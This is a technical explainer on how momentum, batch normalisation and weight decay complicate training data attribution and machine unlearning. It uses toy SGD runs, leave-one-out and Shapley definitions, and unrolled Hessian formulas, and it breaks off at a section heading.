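# How momentum, batch normalisation and weight decay mix the influence of training examples

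## What would it mean for one example to have a share in a model's weights?

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to its training data, usually to individual examples such as a labelled photograph or a stretch of text. The aim is to explain either one of the model's outputs or its weights, the adjustable numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. The related field of machine unlearning studies how to remove an example's influence. Momentum, batch normalisation and weight decay, all ordinary parts of training, complicate both tasks because each ties the effect of one example to the effects of others.

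### The training loop

Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. A loss function scores the model on an example, and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the right label, or to the word that actually comes next. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight against its gradient therefore lowers the loss on that example, provided the move is small enough.

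Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this move many thousands of times. At each step it draws a minibatch, a small group of examples, averages their gradients, and subtracts the average from the weights after multiplying it by a small number, the learning rate. With $w_t$ for the weights at step $t$, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, $B$ for the number of examples in the minibatch and $\ell(z_i, w_t)$ for the loss on example $z_i$, the update is

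$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(z_i, w_t).$$

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Image classifiers are commonly trained for many epochs, but *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that large language models are often trained for only one, so a given text may be used to update the weights only once.

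Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write the final weights as a function of the dataset, of settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, and of random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the minibatches. A definition of "the model without this example" therefore has to specify what happens to the settings and random choices when the example is removed.

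### What practitioners add to the loop

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a decaying sum or average of past gradients, which smooths out the noise from computing each gradient on only a few examples. It stores one extra number per weight, called the momentum buffer.

Adam, the best-known optimiser for neural networks, keeps that decaying average (the first moment) and a second one of squared gradients (the second moment). It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights whose gradients are usually large do not change too much in one step. The optimiser state is two numbers per weight, plus a step counter used to correct both averages for starting at zero. This state holds a lot of information about past data. The language model in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) has about 1.6 billion weights, so training it with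 AdamW, a variant of Adam, carries about 3.2 billion further numbers from each step to the next.

Weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly below one at every step. AdamW does this directly to the weights rather than through the gradient. Researchers introduced weight decay to prevent overfitting, but Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, argues that in today's large training runs its main benefits are steadier training and a lower final loss. Weight decay stores no values of its own between steps. With the settings Apte lists for the language model Kimi K2, a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.99998 per step. This shrinks the weights very little in one step, but the effect compounds over the many steps of a training run.

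Batch normalisation works on the intermediate values (activations) that a layer produces. For each channel, it subtracts the mean over the current minibatch, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the values in a stable range and speeds up training. Besides the scale and shift, it stores running statistics, which are averages of the minibatch means and variances, because a finished model often has to process a single input without a minibatch.

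No single model needs all of this. Most language models with a published recipe use AdamW with layer normalisation or the simpler RMSNorm, both of which normalise each example using only its own values, while many convolutional vision models use batch normalisation. The choice of optimiser is changing, however. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports that every prominent language model whose developers disclosed the optimiser was trained with Adam, AdamW or the newer Muon, though several leading developers do not disclose theirs. According to Apte, the large open mixture-of-experts models since 2025 have moved to Muon for their weight matrices and kept AdamW for parts such as the embeddings and normalisation weights. Muon also has a momentum buffer, and its users apply weight decay directly, as in AdamW, so momentum and weight decay remain complications.

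Batch normalisation applies to fewer models. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *SeeDNorm* that language models seldom use it, partly because it can leak information between the examples in a batch. Not all vision models use it either. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), classical vision transformers keep layer normalisation, and many image generators use another scheme.

### Three meanings of "contribution"

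The most literal way to measure what one example $z$ contributed to a trained model is to log every weight update it caused and add them up. Each time $z$ appeared in a minibatch, its contribution to the plain SGD update was $-\frac{\eta_t}{B}\nabla\ell(z, w_t)$.

TracIn, a method from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), turns such a log into a score for a single prediction. It takes the dot product of the gradients of $z$ and a test example at the same moment in training. A positive result means that the step on $z$ lowered the loss on the test example. The ideal form assumes one example per step and no momentum, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. The practical form uses a few saved checkpoints instead of every step.

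*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) uses the log differently. The model's owner records the whole update from every minibatch that contained sensitive data and later subtracts those updates from the trained weights.

Logged updates describe the run that took place. The leave-one-out effect compares that run with a counterfactual run in which $z$ is absent. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, write this effect for a model's performance as $V(D) - V(D \setminus \{z\})$, the score after training on the full dataset $D$ minus the score after training without $z$. One can take the same difference between the weights from the two runs.

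The leave-one-out effect is undefined until we specify what the counterfactual run changes and what it keeps the same. Wang, Song and colleagues remove $z$ from the one step that used it and keep the starting weights and every other minibatch as they were. Bae and colleagues instead aim for the average effect over the random choices in training, which describes the training procedure and only indirectly any particular model. Both are valid, but they are different quantities. Under the first rule, two identical copies of a text can have different effects because they were used at different points in training. Even once the rule is set, measuring the effect directly takes a new training run for every example.

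To divide a performance score among training examples, researchers use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Logged updates and leave-one-out effects weren't designed for this. If examples join the training set one at a time, with a new model trained after each addition, the Shapley value of $z$ is the change in performance when $z$ joins, averaged over all possible orders. The values of all the examples sum to the total performance gain from having the data.

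Ghorbani and Zou show that, up to a constant factor, no other rule meets three fairly mild conditions: an example that never changes anything gets zero, interchangeable examples get equal values, and when performance measures are added together, so are the values. Calculating the values exactly would require a training run for every possible subset of the examples. For their model of heart disease, trained on 1,000 patients, that would be more than $10^{300}$ runs. They instead approximate the values by sampling random orders of the examples.

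Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values can differ widely when a dataset contains duplicates. Suppose a dataset has two identical photographs of a rare bird, and the model can learn the species from either one. Removing one photograph changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although the model would not learn the species if both were removed. The Shapley value credits whichever photograph is added first, and averaging over all orders gives each photograph half the credit. More generally, Bai and Zhi (2026) prove in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* that for an idealised learner that needs only one example from each group of $m$ interchangeable ones, every leave-one-out value is zero and every Shapley value is the worth of the group divided by $m$.

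Leave-one-out effects can also add up to more than the total gain. If a page of questions and a page of answers are useful only together, removing either one destroys the whole gain, so their two effects sum to twice that gain. A leave-one-out effect of zero is poor evidence that the model learned nothing from an example, because other data may have made up for its removal.

### When the three would agree

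None of this would matter if somebody wrote down every example's gradient before training began, and training only added up the resulting moves. Suppose a weight starts at 10. If example A moves it by −1, example B by −2 and example C by −3, it ends at 4.

B's logged update is −2. Without B the weight would have ended at 6, so B's leave-one-out effect is also −2. B moves the weight by −2 whatever order the three examples arrive in, so its Shapley share of the total movement is −2 as well. The three shares sum to the total movement, −6.

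The agreement holds because the change example B makes to the weights does not depend on which other examples are present. It also requires that when B drops out of a minibatch, its place stays empty and the divisor $B$ in the update stays the same. If the update instead averages over the remaining examples, each counts for a little more and the sums no longer match. The quantity divided among the examples must also be the weights, or something that changes linearly with them, which a loss generally does not.

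Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, prove a version of this for the loss. They treat the change in a held-out example's loss over one SGD step as a linear function of the update. A training example's Shapley value for that step is then exactly the TracIn term, which is minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. The minus sign is there because a helpful step lowers the loss. On the language model GPT-2, they found that the approximation's relative error was generally below 10% for a single step, and below 4% when they also accounted for curvature.

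Those errors occur within a single step. The method also takes the weights at the start of each step as given, so if $z$ changed what the model learned from later examples, the method attributes that change to the later examples. This is a reasonable way to account for a training run, but it does not give the leave-one-out effect.

In real training the three meanings are not equivalent even under plain SGD, because the optimiser computes each gradient at weights that earlier examples have already changed. The inventors of amnesiac unlearning acknowledge this with an example of three batches. Training on all three in order and then subtracting the middle batch's update gives a different model from training on only the first and last, because the last batch would have produced a different update from a different starting point. For the same reason, *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*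 (2022) describes the method's guarantees as only approximate.

### Who needs the answer

People who debug data mostly want to rank the examples in a large dataset, much of it scraped from the web or labelled in a hurry, so that the ones most likely to be causing problems come first. A score can be wrong in size and still be useful for this if it gets the order about right.

Leave-one-out values do not always rank examples correctly. Ghorbani and Zou searched for mislabelled examples in three datasets, using a different type of model for each, by inspecting the lowest-valued examples first. Ranking by Shapley value revealed the errors soonest in all three. Ranking by leave-one-out value worked reasonably well for a logistic regression but hardly better than random inspection for the other two models. At a larger scale, Wang, Mittal and colleagues assigned negative values to roughly 16% of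 the Pile, an already curated text collection, and a model trained without that part learned faster.

People who price data need shares that add up, because they have one sum of money to divide. The definition they choose determines who gets paid. The owner of either bird photograph receives nothing under leave-one-out, but under Shapley receives half the value the two photographs add together. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found that a training text still contributed substantially to the model's performance on a rewrite that kept only the topic. They conclude that some owners deserve a royalty even when the output does not resemble their work. Their conclusion relies on step-by-step accounting, and a court might well prefer to ask what the model would have done without the text.

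Deletion requests narrow the choice of definition. When a person invokes the right to be forgotten, the natural standard is the model that a counterfactual run without their data would have produced. Neither a ranking of examples nor a fair share supplies that model. The logged updates are the easiest thing to subtract, and *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) describes amnesiac unlearning as a way to answer such requests, but the subtracted updates are not the same as the leave-one-out effect. How much of the example's influence remains depends on everything that happened in training after the model saw it, and an outsider may also be unable to check.

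## Does plain gradient descent already mix training examples?

Plain SGD already mixes the influence of training examples. It computes each gradient using weights that earlier examples have already changed, so an example's effect on the model depends on which examples come before and after it. Momentum, batch normalisation and weight decay are responsible only for the mixing they add to this.

### A run of three steps

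A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show the effect. Each training example is a number $x$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$. The gradient is $w-x$, so a step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the example. The weight starts at 0, and training uses one example per step, in the order 1, 2, 4. The first step moves the weight to 0.1. The second adds a tenth of the distance from 0.1 to 2, which is 0.19, and the third adds 0.371, bringing the weight to 0.661.

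If we skip the first step and keep the other two, the weight goes to 0.2 and then to 0.58. The first example's leave-one-out effect is therefore 0.081, although its logged update was 0.1. The difference of 0.019 arises because the first example had already raised the weight, which made the second update 0.19 instead of 0.2 and the third 0.371 instead of 0.38.

The order of the examples matters too. With the same examples in the order 4, 2, 1, the run ends with the weight at 0.604, and skipping $x=1$ lowers the final weight by only 0.044. This example now comes last, so no later step reduces its effect, but it moves the weight less because the weight is already at 0.56 and closer to 1.

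### When the shares add up

Each step in this run can be written as $w_{t+1} = 0.9\,w_t + 0.1\,x_t$, which keeps 90% of the current weight and adds 10% of the example's value. After all three steps, the final weight is $0.081 \times 1 + 0.09 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4$, so each example contributes a separate term that shrinks by 10% with every later step.

| Example | Logged update | Effect of skipping its step | Discounted pull |
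|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 0.100 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| $x=2$ | 0.190 | 0.171 | 0.180 |
| $x=4$ | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.400 |
| Sum | 0.661 | 0.623 | 0.661 |

The discounted pulls add up to the final weight. Each one measures how much that weight would change if the step still took place but the example's value were set to 0. Skipping a step altogether also removes its 90% factor, which shrinks the contributions of earlier examples, so the effects in the third column add up to less than 0.661. For the same reason, skipping the first two steps together lowers the result by 0.261, while their separate effects sum to 0.252. The gap is smaller in a large minibatch, where one example accounts for only a small part of the step's shrinking.

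Even this limited additivity depends on the loss being quadratic. The curvature of the loss, the rate at which its gradient changes with the weight, is 1 everywhere, so each later step shrinks an earlier contribution by the same 10% whatever the weight's value.

Suppose instead that the third example has the gradient $w^2-4$, whose curvature is $2w$. After two steps the weight is 0.09 + 0.2, with 0.09 from $x=1$ and 0.2 from $x=2$. The third step squares that sum, which produces the cross term $2 \times 0.09 \times 0.2$. After multiplication by the learning rate, this term lowers the final weight by 0.0036, but only if both earlier examples were used. Any way of dividing that effect between them is therefore a convention. Neural networks have many such terms, because the weights of one layer multiply the outputs of another.

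### Following one change to the end of training

For a model with many weights, the Hessian replaces the single curvature number. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how fast the gradient for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ increases. Multiplying the Hessian by a small change in the weights gives approximately the resulting change in the gradient.

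Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, used this to estimate a leave-one-out effect without a new training run. Let $w_t$ be the weights in the actual run and $w'_t$ the weights in a counterfactual run that leaves example $z$ out of step $s$. The two runs are identical up to that step. If $z$'s place in the minibatch stays empty and the divisor $B$ stays the same, the difference just afterwards is exactly the logged update:

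$$w_{s+1} - w'_{s+1} = -\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla \ell(z, w_s).$$

From then on both runs use the same minibatches, but they compute gradients at slightly different weights. With $H_t$ for the Hessian of the minibatch loss at step $t$, the gradients differ by about $H_t(w_t - w'_t)$. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives

$$w_{t+1} - w'_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)(w_t - w'_t),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Repeating this for every remaining step up to the last gives the unrolled formula:

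$$w_T - w'_T \approx (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\left(-\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla \ell(z,w_s)\right).$$

In the three-step run, each bracket is 0.9, so the formula gives $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$, which is the exact answer. The dot product of this vector with a test example's gradient at the end of training estimates the change in the loss on that example.

Hara and colleagues called the quantity they estimated SGD-influence. Wang, Song and colleagues call their one-step version trajectory-specific leave-one-out, and researchers still use it as the target when they test such estimates.

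The formula is exact when the example appears once and the curvature does not change with the weights. Otherwise it has an error. With the altered third example, the formula gives an effect of 0.08478 for $x=1$, while the true effect is 0.08559. The gap of 0.00081 is the learning rate times the square of 0.09, the distance between the two runs just before the third step. Such errors are small as long as the two runs stay close together.

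Using an example more than once adds another error. For training over several epochs, Hara and colleagues unroll each use of the example separately and add the results. Suppose the original run has a fourth step that uses $x=1$ again. The run then ends at 0.6949, compared with 0.58 if both uses are left out. The true difference is 0.1149, but the two unrolled effects sum to only 0.1068. The sum is too small because the estimate for the first use includes the 10% shrinking caused by the second, which would not happen in a run without the example.

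Theoretical limits on the error are of little use for predicting it in a typical run. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Hara and colleagues prove a limit that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang, Song and colleagues prove one that does not grow with the length of training, but they assume that curvature fades during training and that the learning rates, added over the whole run, stay below a fixed total, so a longer run cannot move the weights much further than a short one. In the experiments in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the error of this kind of first-order estimate grew with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining.

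Using the formula is laborious but possible. The Hessian of a model with a million weights has a trillion entries, but software can compute its product with a vector without writing out the matrix. Hara and colleagues start from the test example's gradient and work backwards through training, multiplying by one bracket at a time. One backward pass scores every training example for that test example. However, the method needs the weights from every training step. Bae and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, exact unrolling had only been applied to models with up to 300,000 weights.

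### Which examples keep their effect

The brackets in the formula determine how much of an early update remains. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, each step multiplies the difference between the runs by $1-\eta\sigma$. With a learning rate of 0.1, about 0.003% of the difference remains after 100 steps if the curvature is 1, and 99% remains if it is 0.001. A single example's update usually has components in many directions, so later training can erase some of them and leave others nearly intact.

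Plain SGD can also increase the difference. Where the curvature is negative, as it can be in a neural network, the factor is above 1. At a curvature of −0.1, the same 100 steps would multiply the difference by 2.7.

The curvature comes from the later minibatches, so an example's effect depends on what the model trains on afterwards. Wang, Song and colleagues show this by approximating each Hessian with products of the examples' own gradients. In the resulting formula, a later example reduces an earlier one's effect to the extent that their gradients point the same way. Their example is an early text about quantum computing, which ends up making little difference if many similar texts follow, because the model could have learned the same things from them, but keeps more of its effect if few do.

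As with the two photographs of the rare bird, the model still has the knowledge, so this process differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an ability when it trains on unrelated data.

A batch's position in training affects its influence in practice as well as in small examples. Wang, Song and colleagues estimated the influence of each batch on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, which they trained on 1% of the Pile. After dividing the influence by the learning rate, they found that it was high in a very brief opening phase, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. They attribute the first phase to large gradients that soon shrink, and the later rise to late batches having fewer steps after them.

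These estimates use a formula for plain SGD as a stand-in for Adam. In a separate experiment that fits the pattern, choosing the training data carefully only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 improved the model about as much as choosing it carefully throughout.

### What can be subtracted cheaply

Anyone who wants to remove an example would like to separate the part of its effect that is easy to find from the part that is not. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, do this by rewriting the whole run in terms of gradients and Hessians at the starting weights, whereas Hara and colleagues use the weights that the run actually visited. With $g_i$ and $H_i$ for the gradient and Hessian of minibatch $i$ at $w_0$, and a constant learning rate $\eta$, they obtain

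$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} g_i + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i), \qquad f(i) = -\eta H_i\Big(-\eta\sum_{j<i} g_j + \sum_{j<i} f(j)\Big),$$

with $f(0)=0$. The first sum is where training would end if every minibatch had computed its gradient before training began. The second corrects for the fact that the weights were moving. The large bracket is how far earlier steps have moved them, and $H_i$ turns that distance into a change in the gradient at step $i$.

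For the original three-step run, the first sum is 0.7 and the second is −0.039, for a total of 0.661. The terms that involve $x=1$ contribute −0.019 to the second sum, which matches the amount by which the logged update for $x=1$ exceeded its effect. The other −0.02 comes from $x=2$ changing the update on $x=4$.

The first sum does not depend on the order of the examples. If training lasts $m$ epochs with minibatches of $b$ examples, adding $\frac{\eta m}{b}\nabla\ell(z,w_0)$ to the final weights removes example $z$'s part in that sum. This method, which Thudi and colleagues call "single gradient unlearning", needs one gradient and no log of the training run.

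The second sum takes the most computation. Its largest terms each pair the gradient of one minibatch with the Hessian of a later one. In a run of $t$ steps, a given minibatch forms such a pair with each of the $t-1$ others, and each term takes at least as much work to compute as a gradient. With one example per step, computing all the terms that involve $z$ therefore takes about as much work as retraining, which would give the exact answer.

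For larger minibatches, Thudi and colleagues estimate that the computation needed is $1/b$ of that for training, because only $z$'s share of its minibatch matters. That seems too low for an early example, because its gradient has to be paired with the Hessians of later minibatches, which depend on every example in them. Either way, the terms here are well defined, and the obstacle to calculating them is the amount of computation.

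Thudi and colleagues estimate how much of the removed data's influence remains after single gradient unlearning. Their estimate rises with the learning rate, the number of steps, the typical value of the loss's largest curvature, and how far the weights move. They compared it with the actual distance between the unlearned weights and those of a model retrained without the data. Across 160 training set-ups, the correlation was 0.90 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.88 on CIFAR-100, its hundred-class counterpart.

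The experiments on these image classifiers used a constant learning rate and no momentum, Adam or data augmentation, because the derivation assumes plain SGD. The code they were adapted from reaches 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, while their standard version reached about 77%. The measurements are good evidence that the expansion describes plain SGD on small networks, but they date from 2021 and don't show how large the leftover would be in a model trained with current methods.

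### Why subtracting the log leaves a residue

Amnesiac unlearning uses logged updates, which record the gradients at the weights where training computed them, but the log doesn't show how the example changed later updates. Subtracting the first update from the three-step run gives 0.561, while the counterfactual run ends at 0.58. The subtraction removes 0.1, but only 0.081 of the example's effect remains after the three steps.

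The method subtracts the logged update and ignores all the brackets in front of it in the unrolled formula. This causes no error for the last training step, which has no brackets, but the error can become very large for early steps. If the three-step run continued for another 100 steps with the same kind of loss, the first example's effect would fall to about 0.000002. Subtracting 0.1 at that point would leave the weight much further from the counterfactual run's final weight than making no change.

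The method also removes other examples' contributions, because the log holds whole minibatch updates. If an example appeared once in each of ten epochs, in minibatches of 100, erasing it subtracts ten updates that also include 990 gradients from other examples. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*'s experiments, accuracy stayed close to its original level when the method removed at most 1% of the updates, and dropped quickly beyond that. A little further training restored the accuracy but also changed the weights again, so the final model is neither the original minus the logged updates nor the model from the counterfactual run.

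*Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) points out that using amnesiac unlearning on two sets of examples one after the other gives the same result as using it on both together. This helps when handling a stream of deletion requests, provided that no update is subtracted twice. But training does not share this property of subtraction. Subtracting the first two updates of the three-step run removes 0.29, whether it is done one at a time or together. Skipping both steps lowers the result by 0.261, which, as the table showed, differs from the sum of the effects of skipping each alone.

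The residue may be hard to detect from the model's outputs. "Amnesiac Machine Learning" introduced amnesiac unlearning and tested it with a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. The attack recognised 97% of the target examples before unlearning and none immediately afterwards. The paper cautions that such attacks do not measure how much information a model retains.

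Thudi and colleagues later tested this directly by applying amnesiac unlearning in 27 set-ups and comparing a membership-based risk score with the distance between the resulting weights and those of a retrained model. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, so a low risk score did not mean that the weights were close to the retrained ones.

Plain SGD at least keeps the log simple, because an example's gradient enters only the updates of the minibatches that contain it. The example affects later updates only through the weights. If the optimiser stores information about past gradients, the example can also affect later updates through that stored state.

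## How does momentum spread one example's gradient over later steps?

With momentum, an example's gradient keeps moving the weights after the step in which it was computed. The optimiser adds the gradient to a buffer and applies a shrinking share of it at every later step. As in plain SGD, the example also affects later steps indirectly, because it changes the weights at which later gradients are computed.

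### Two versions of the formula

The classical version is heavy-ball momentum, which Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, describes as gradient descent with a short-term memory. With $g_t$ for the minibatch gradient at step $t$, $v_t$ for the buffer and $\beta$ for a number between 0 and 1, often 0.9, the update is

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta v_{t+1}.$$

Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives plain SGD. The averaged form, which Adam uses for its first moment, scales each new gradient down so that the buffer is a weighted average of past gradients instead of a sum:

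$$m_{t+1} = \beta m_t + (1-\beta) g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta m_{t+1}.$$

If both buffers start at zero, the two forms produce the same weights when the averaged form's learning rate is $1/(1-\beta)$ times as large, which is ten times for $\beta = 0.9$. So at the same learning rate as plain SGD, heavy-ball momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ eventually moves the weights ten times as far for each gradient. Some of the differences below are due to these larger steps.

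### How much a position counts

Suppose for now that the gradients are fixed in advance, so that nothing the optimiser does can change them. In the averaged form, a gradient at position $r$ in a window of $K$ steps moves the weights by $\eta(1-\beta)$ times itself at its own step, by $\beta$ times that amount at the next step, and so on to the end of the window. Leaving out the learning rate, the total is

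$$(1-\beta)\left(1+\beta+\dots+\beta^{K-r}\right) = 1-\beta^{K-r+1}.$$

Sweeney (2026) calls this the gradient's impulse weight in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*. For heavy-ball momentum, the weight is the same number divided by $1-\beta$. Under plain SGD, every gradient has a weight of 1, wherever it appears.

With $\beta = 0.9$ and a window of 16 steps, the impulse weight falls from 0.815 at the first position to 0.100 at the last. The same gradient therefore contributes about an eighth as much at the end of the window as at the start.

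Most of that missing contribution is only delayed. The last gradient in the window still has 90% of its weight to come, which the buffer applies if training continues. After 44 more steps, the first and last gradients in the window would have weights of 0.998 and 0.991. In a long run with a constant learning rate, momentum therefore makes a gradient's position matter only in the last few dozen steps. If the learning rate is falling, position matters over more of the run, because the optimiser multiplies each delayed share by the learning rate at the step when it applies that share.

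The delay depends on $\beta$. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the average age of the gradients in an ordinary momentum buffer as $\beta/(1-\beta)$ steps, which is 9 steps for $\beta = 0.9$ and 99 for $\beta = 0.99$.

### The three-step run with momentum

The earlier three-step run started with the weight at 0 and used the examples 1, 2 and 4 with a learning rate of 0.1. With heavy-ball momentum and $\beta = 0.9$, the first step puts a gradient of −1 in the buffer and moves the weight to 0.1, as before. At the second step the new gradient is −1.9 and the buffer becomes $0.9 \times (-1) - 1.9 = -2.8$, so the weight moves to 0.38. At the third step the buffer becomes −6.14 and the weight ends at 0.994.

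Momentum makes the log of updates harder to interpret. The third update is 0.614, but only 0.362 of it comes from the gradient of $x=4$. The other 0.252 comes from the two earlier gradients, which are still in the buffer. Subtracting this update to remove $x=4$ would also remove part of what the other two examples contributed.

| Example | Update at its own step | All movement from its gradient | Discounted pull |
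|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.234 |
| $x=2$ | 0.280 | 0.361 | 0.360 |
| $x=4$ | 0.614 | 0.362 | 0.400 |
| Sum | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

Each column sums to the final weight but divides it differently. The second column of numbers follows each gradient through the buffer. The third, defined as in the run without momentum, also includes each example's effect on later gradients.

Without the first example, the run ends at 0.76, so that example's leave-one-out effect is 0.234. This is smaller than the 0.271 its gradient contributed because the example also reduced the later gradients, as it did under plain SGD. Without momentum, the effect was 0.081.

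The two runs also end with different buffers, −6.14 with the first example and −5.6 without it. This difference of 0.54 does not affect the trained model's predictions, which depend only on the weights, but it does affect the weights if training resumes from the saved optimiser state.

With momentum, the measured effect of $x=2$ depends on how we leave it out. If we delete its step, the run ends at 0.58, and the effect is 0.414. If we keep the step but set its gradient to zero, the buffer still moves the weight during that step and then shrinks. The run then ends at 0.652, and the effect is 0.342. Under plain SGD, a step with a zero gradient does nothing, so both methods give the same result. In a minibatch, the step still happens because of the other examples, so setting the omitted example's gradient to zero is the natural choice.

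### Why the buffer is not the real difficulty

Momentum by itself still allows the weights to be divided up among the training examples. With fixed gradients, the total movement is a sum in which each gradient appears once, multiplied by its impulse weight. No term depends on two examples together, so each example's share is exact whichever others are present. The toy run shows that the discounted pulls still add up when the gradients change with the weight, provided the loss is quadratic.

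The difficulty comes from combining momentum with curvature. In the earlier variation with the gradient $w^2-4$, the cross term between the first two examples lowered the final weight by 0.0036. With heavy-ball momentum it lowers the final weight by 0.0072, because the first example has moved the weight by 0.18 instead of 0.09 before the third step squares the weight. The cross term also leaves ten times as much, 0.072, in the buffer, which would affect later steps.

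To follow one example's effect, we now have to keep track of two differences between the actual and counterfactual runs, $\delta w_t$ in the weights and $\delta v_t$ in the buffer. Each changes the other:

$$\delta v_{t+1} \approx \beta\,\delta v_t + H_t\,\delta w_t, \qquad \delta w_{t+1} = \delta w_t - \eta\,\delta v_{t+1}.$$

A difference in the weights still changes the next gradient through the Hessian $H_t$, but that change now enters the buffer and moves the weights again at later steps. If the Hessian were zero, the difference in the buffer would just shrink to $\beta$ times its size at each step.

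As Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) note in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, heavy-ball momentum has no memory once the weights and the buffer are treated as one combined state, because the next state depends only on the current state and the next minibatch. The unrolled formula therefore still works, with a vector twice as long. This makes the calculation somewhat more demanding, but it still needs only one Hessian product per step. The influence estimator in *HYDRA* (2021) covers gradient descent with momentum, and *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) extends another estimator to the averaged form of momentum.

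The buffer may be unnecessary in some settings. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that an update rule without memory can approximate heavy-ball momentum to any chosen precision. When every step uses the full dataset, this rule is roughly plain gradient descent on a slightly different loss.

### An effect that grows, fades and changes sign

In the toy run under plain SGD, an example's effect only shrinks after its own step, but this is not always true with momentum. The table continues the toy run past its third step and shows the difference that $x=1$ makes. Because the curvature is constant, the values do not depend on which examples come next.

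| Steps completed | Weight difference, plain SGD | Weight difference, heavy-ball | Buffer difference, heavy-ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −1.000 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.234 | −0.540 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.259 | −0.252 |
| 7 | 0.053 | 0.179 | 0.484 |
| 10 | 0.039 | −0.015 | 0.654 |
| 14 | 0.025 | −0.156 | 0.110 |

The effect peaks at the fourth step, three steps after the only use of the example. By the tenth step it has changed sign, and the weight is slightly lower than it would have been without the example, which had first pulled it up. The higher weight makes later gradients push it back down, and the buffer keeps applying those pushes after they have cancelled the original difference. At the tenth step the two runs have almost the same weight, but their buffers differ by 0.654 and soon drive the weights apart again. Someone who compared only the weights then would wrongly conclude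 that the example no longer mattered.

Goh works out when such oscillations occur on a quadratic loss. In the toy run's settings, they occur along any direction with a curvature above about 0.026, and their size shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{\beta}$, about 0.949, per step. At a curvature of 1, the effect therefore fades more slowly than under plain SGD, which has a factor of 0.9. In a nearly flat direction, with a curvature of 0.001, it fades faster under heavy-ball momentum because the steps are effectively ten times as large. Once the buffer has applied most of the gradient, heavy-ball momentum removes about 10% of the effect over 100 steps, while plain SGD removes only 1%.

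Neural networks show delayed effects too. Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, trained pairs of small image classifiers that differed in a single gradient and then used the same minibatches. Over the next 12 steps, the size of the immediate effect on the loss correlated only moderately with the largest effect, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.57 for the two types of network. Tracking the weights and both of AdamW's moments raised the correlations to 0.89 and 0.76. Increasing $\beta$ for the first moment from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplied the accumulated response by about 14 in one type of network and 12 in the other.

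In *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) erased the buffer to test whether it causes such delayed effects. They trained two copies of an image classifier for a few steps on the same images, but augmented the images differently for each copy, for example with colour changes for one and blur for the other. They then trained both copies on the same second batch and measured whether this brought the copies' predictions closer together or drove them further apart.

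When the momentum buffer was kept, the second batch drove the predictions apart in 35 of 50 set-ups and brought them together in 12, with no clear change in the other three. Resetting the buffer before the second batch changed these counts to 22 apart and 25 together, and reversed the direction of the effect in 14 set-ups. With momentum switched off from the start, keeping the optimiser state gave the same results as resetting it.

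The toy run behaves similarly. The effect of $x=1$ grows from 0.234 to 0.259 between the third and fourth steps, but it shrinks to 0.211 if both runs reset their buffers after the third step. The reset is a slightly imprecise test, because it also makes the next few steps smaller while the buffer refills. The experiments also covered only a few steps at a time, on small images.

### After the buffer has emptied

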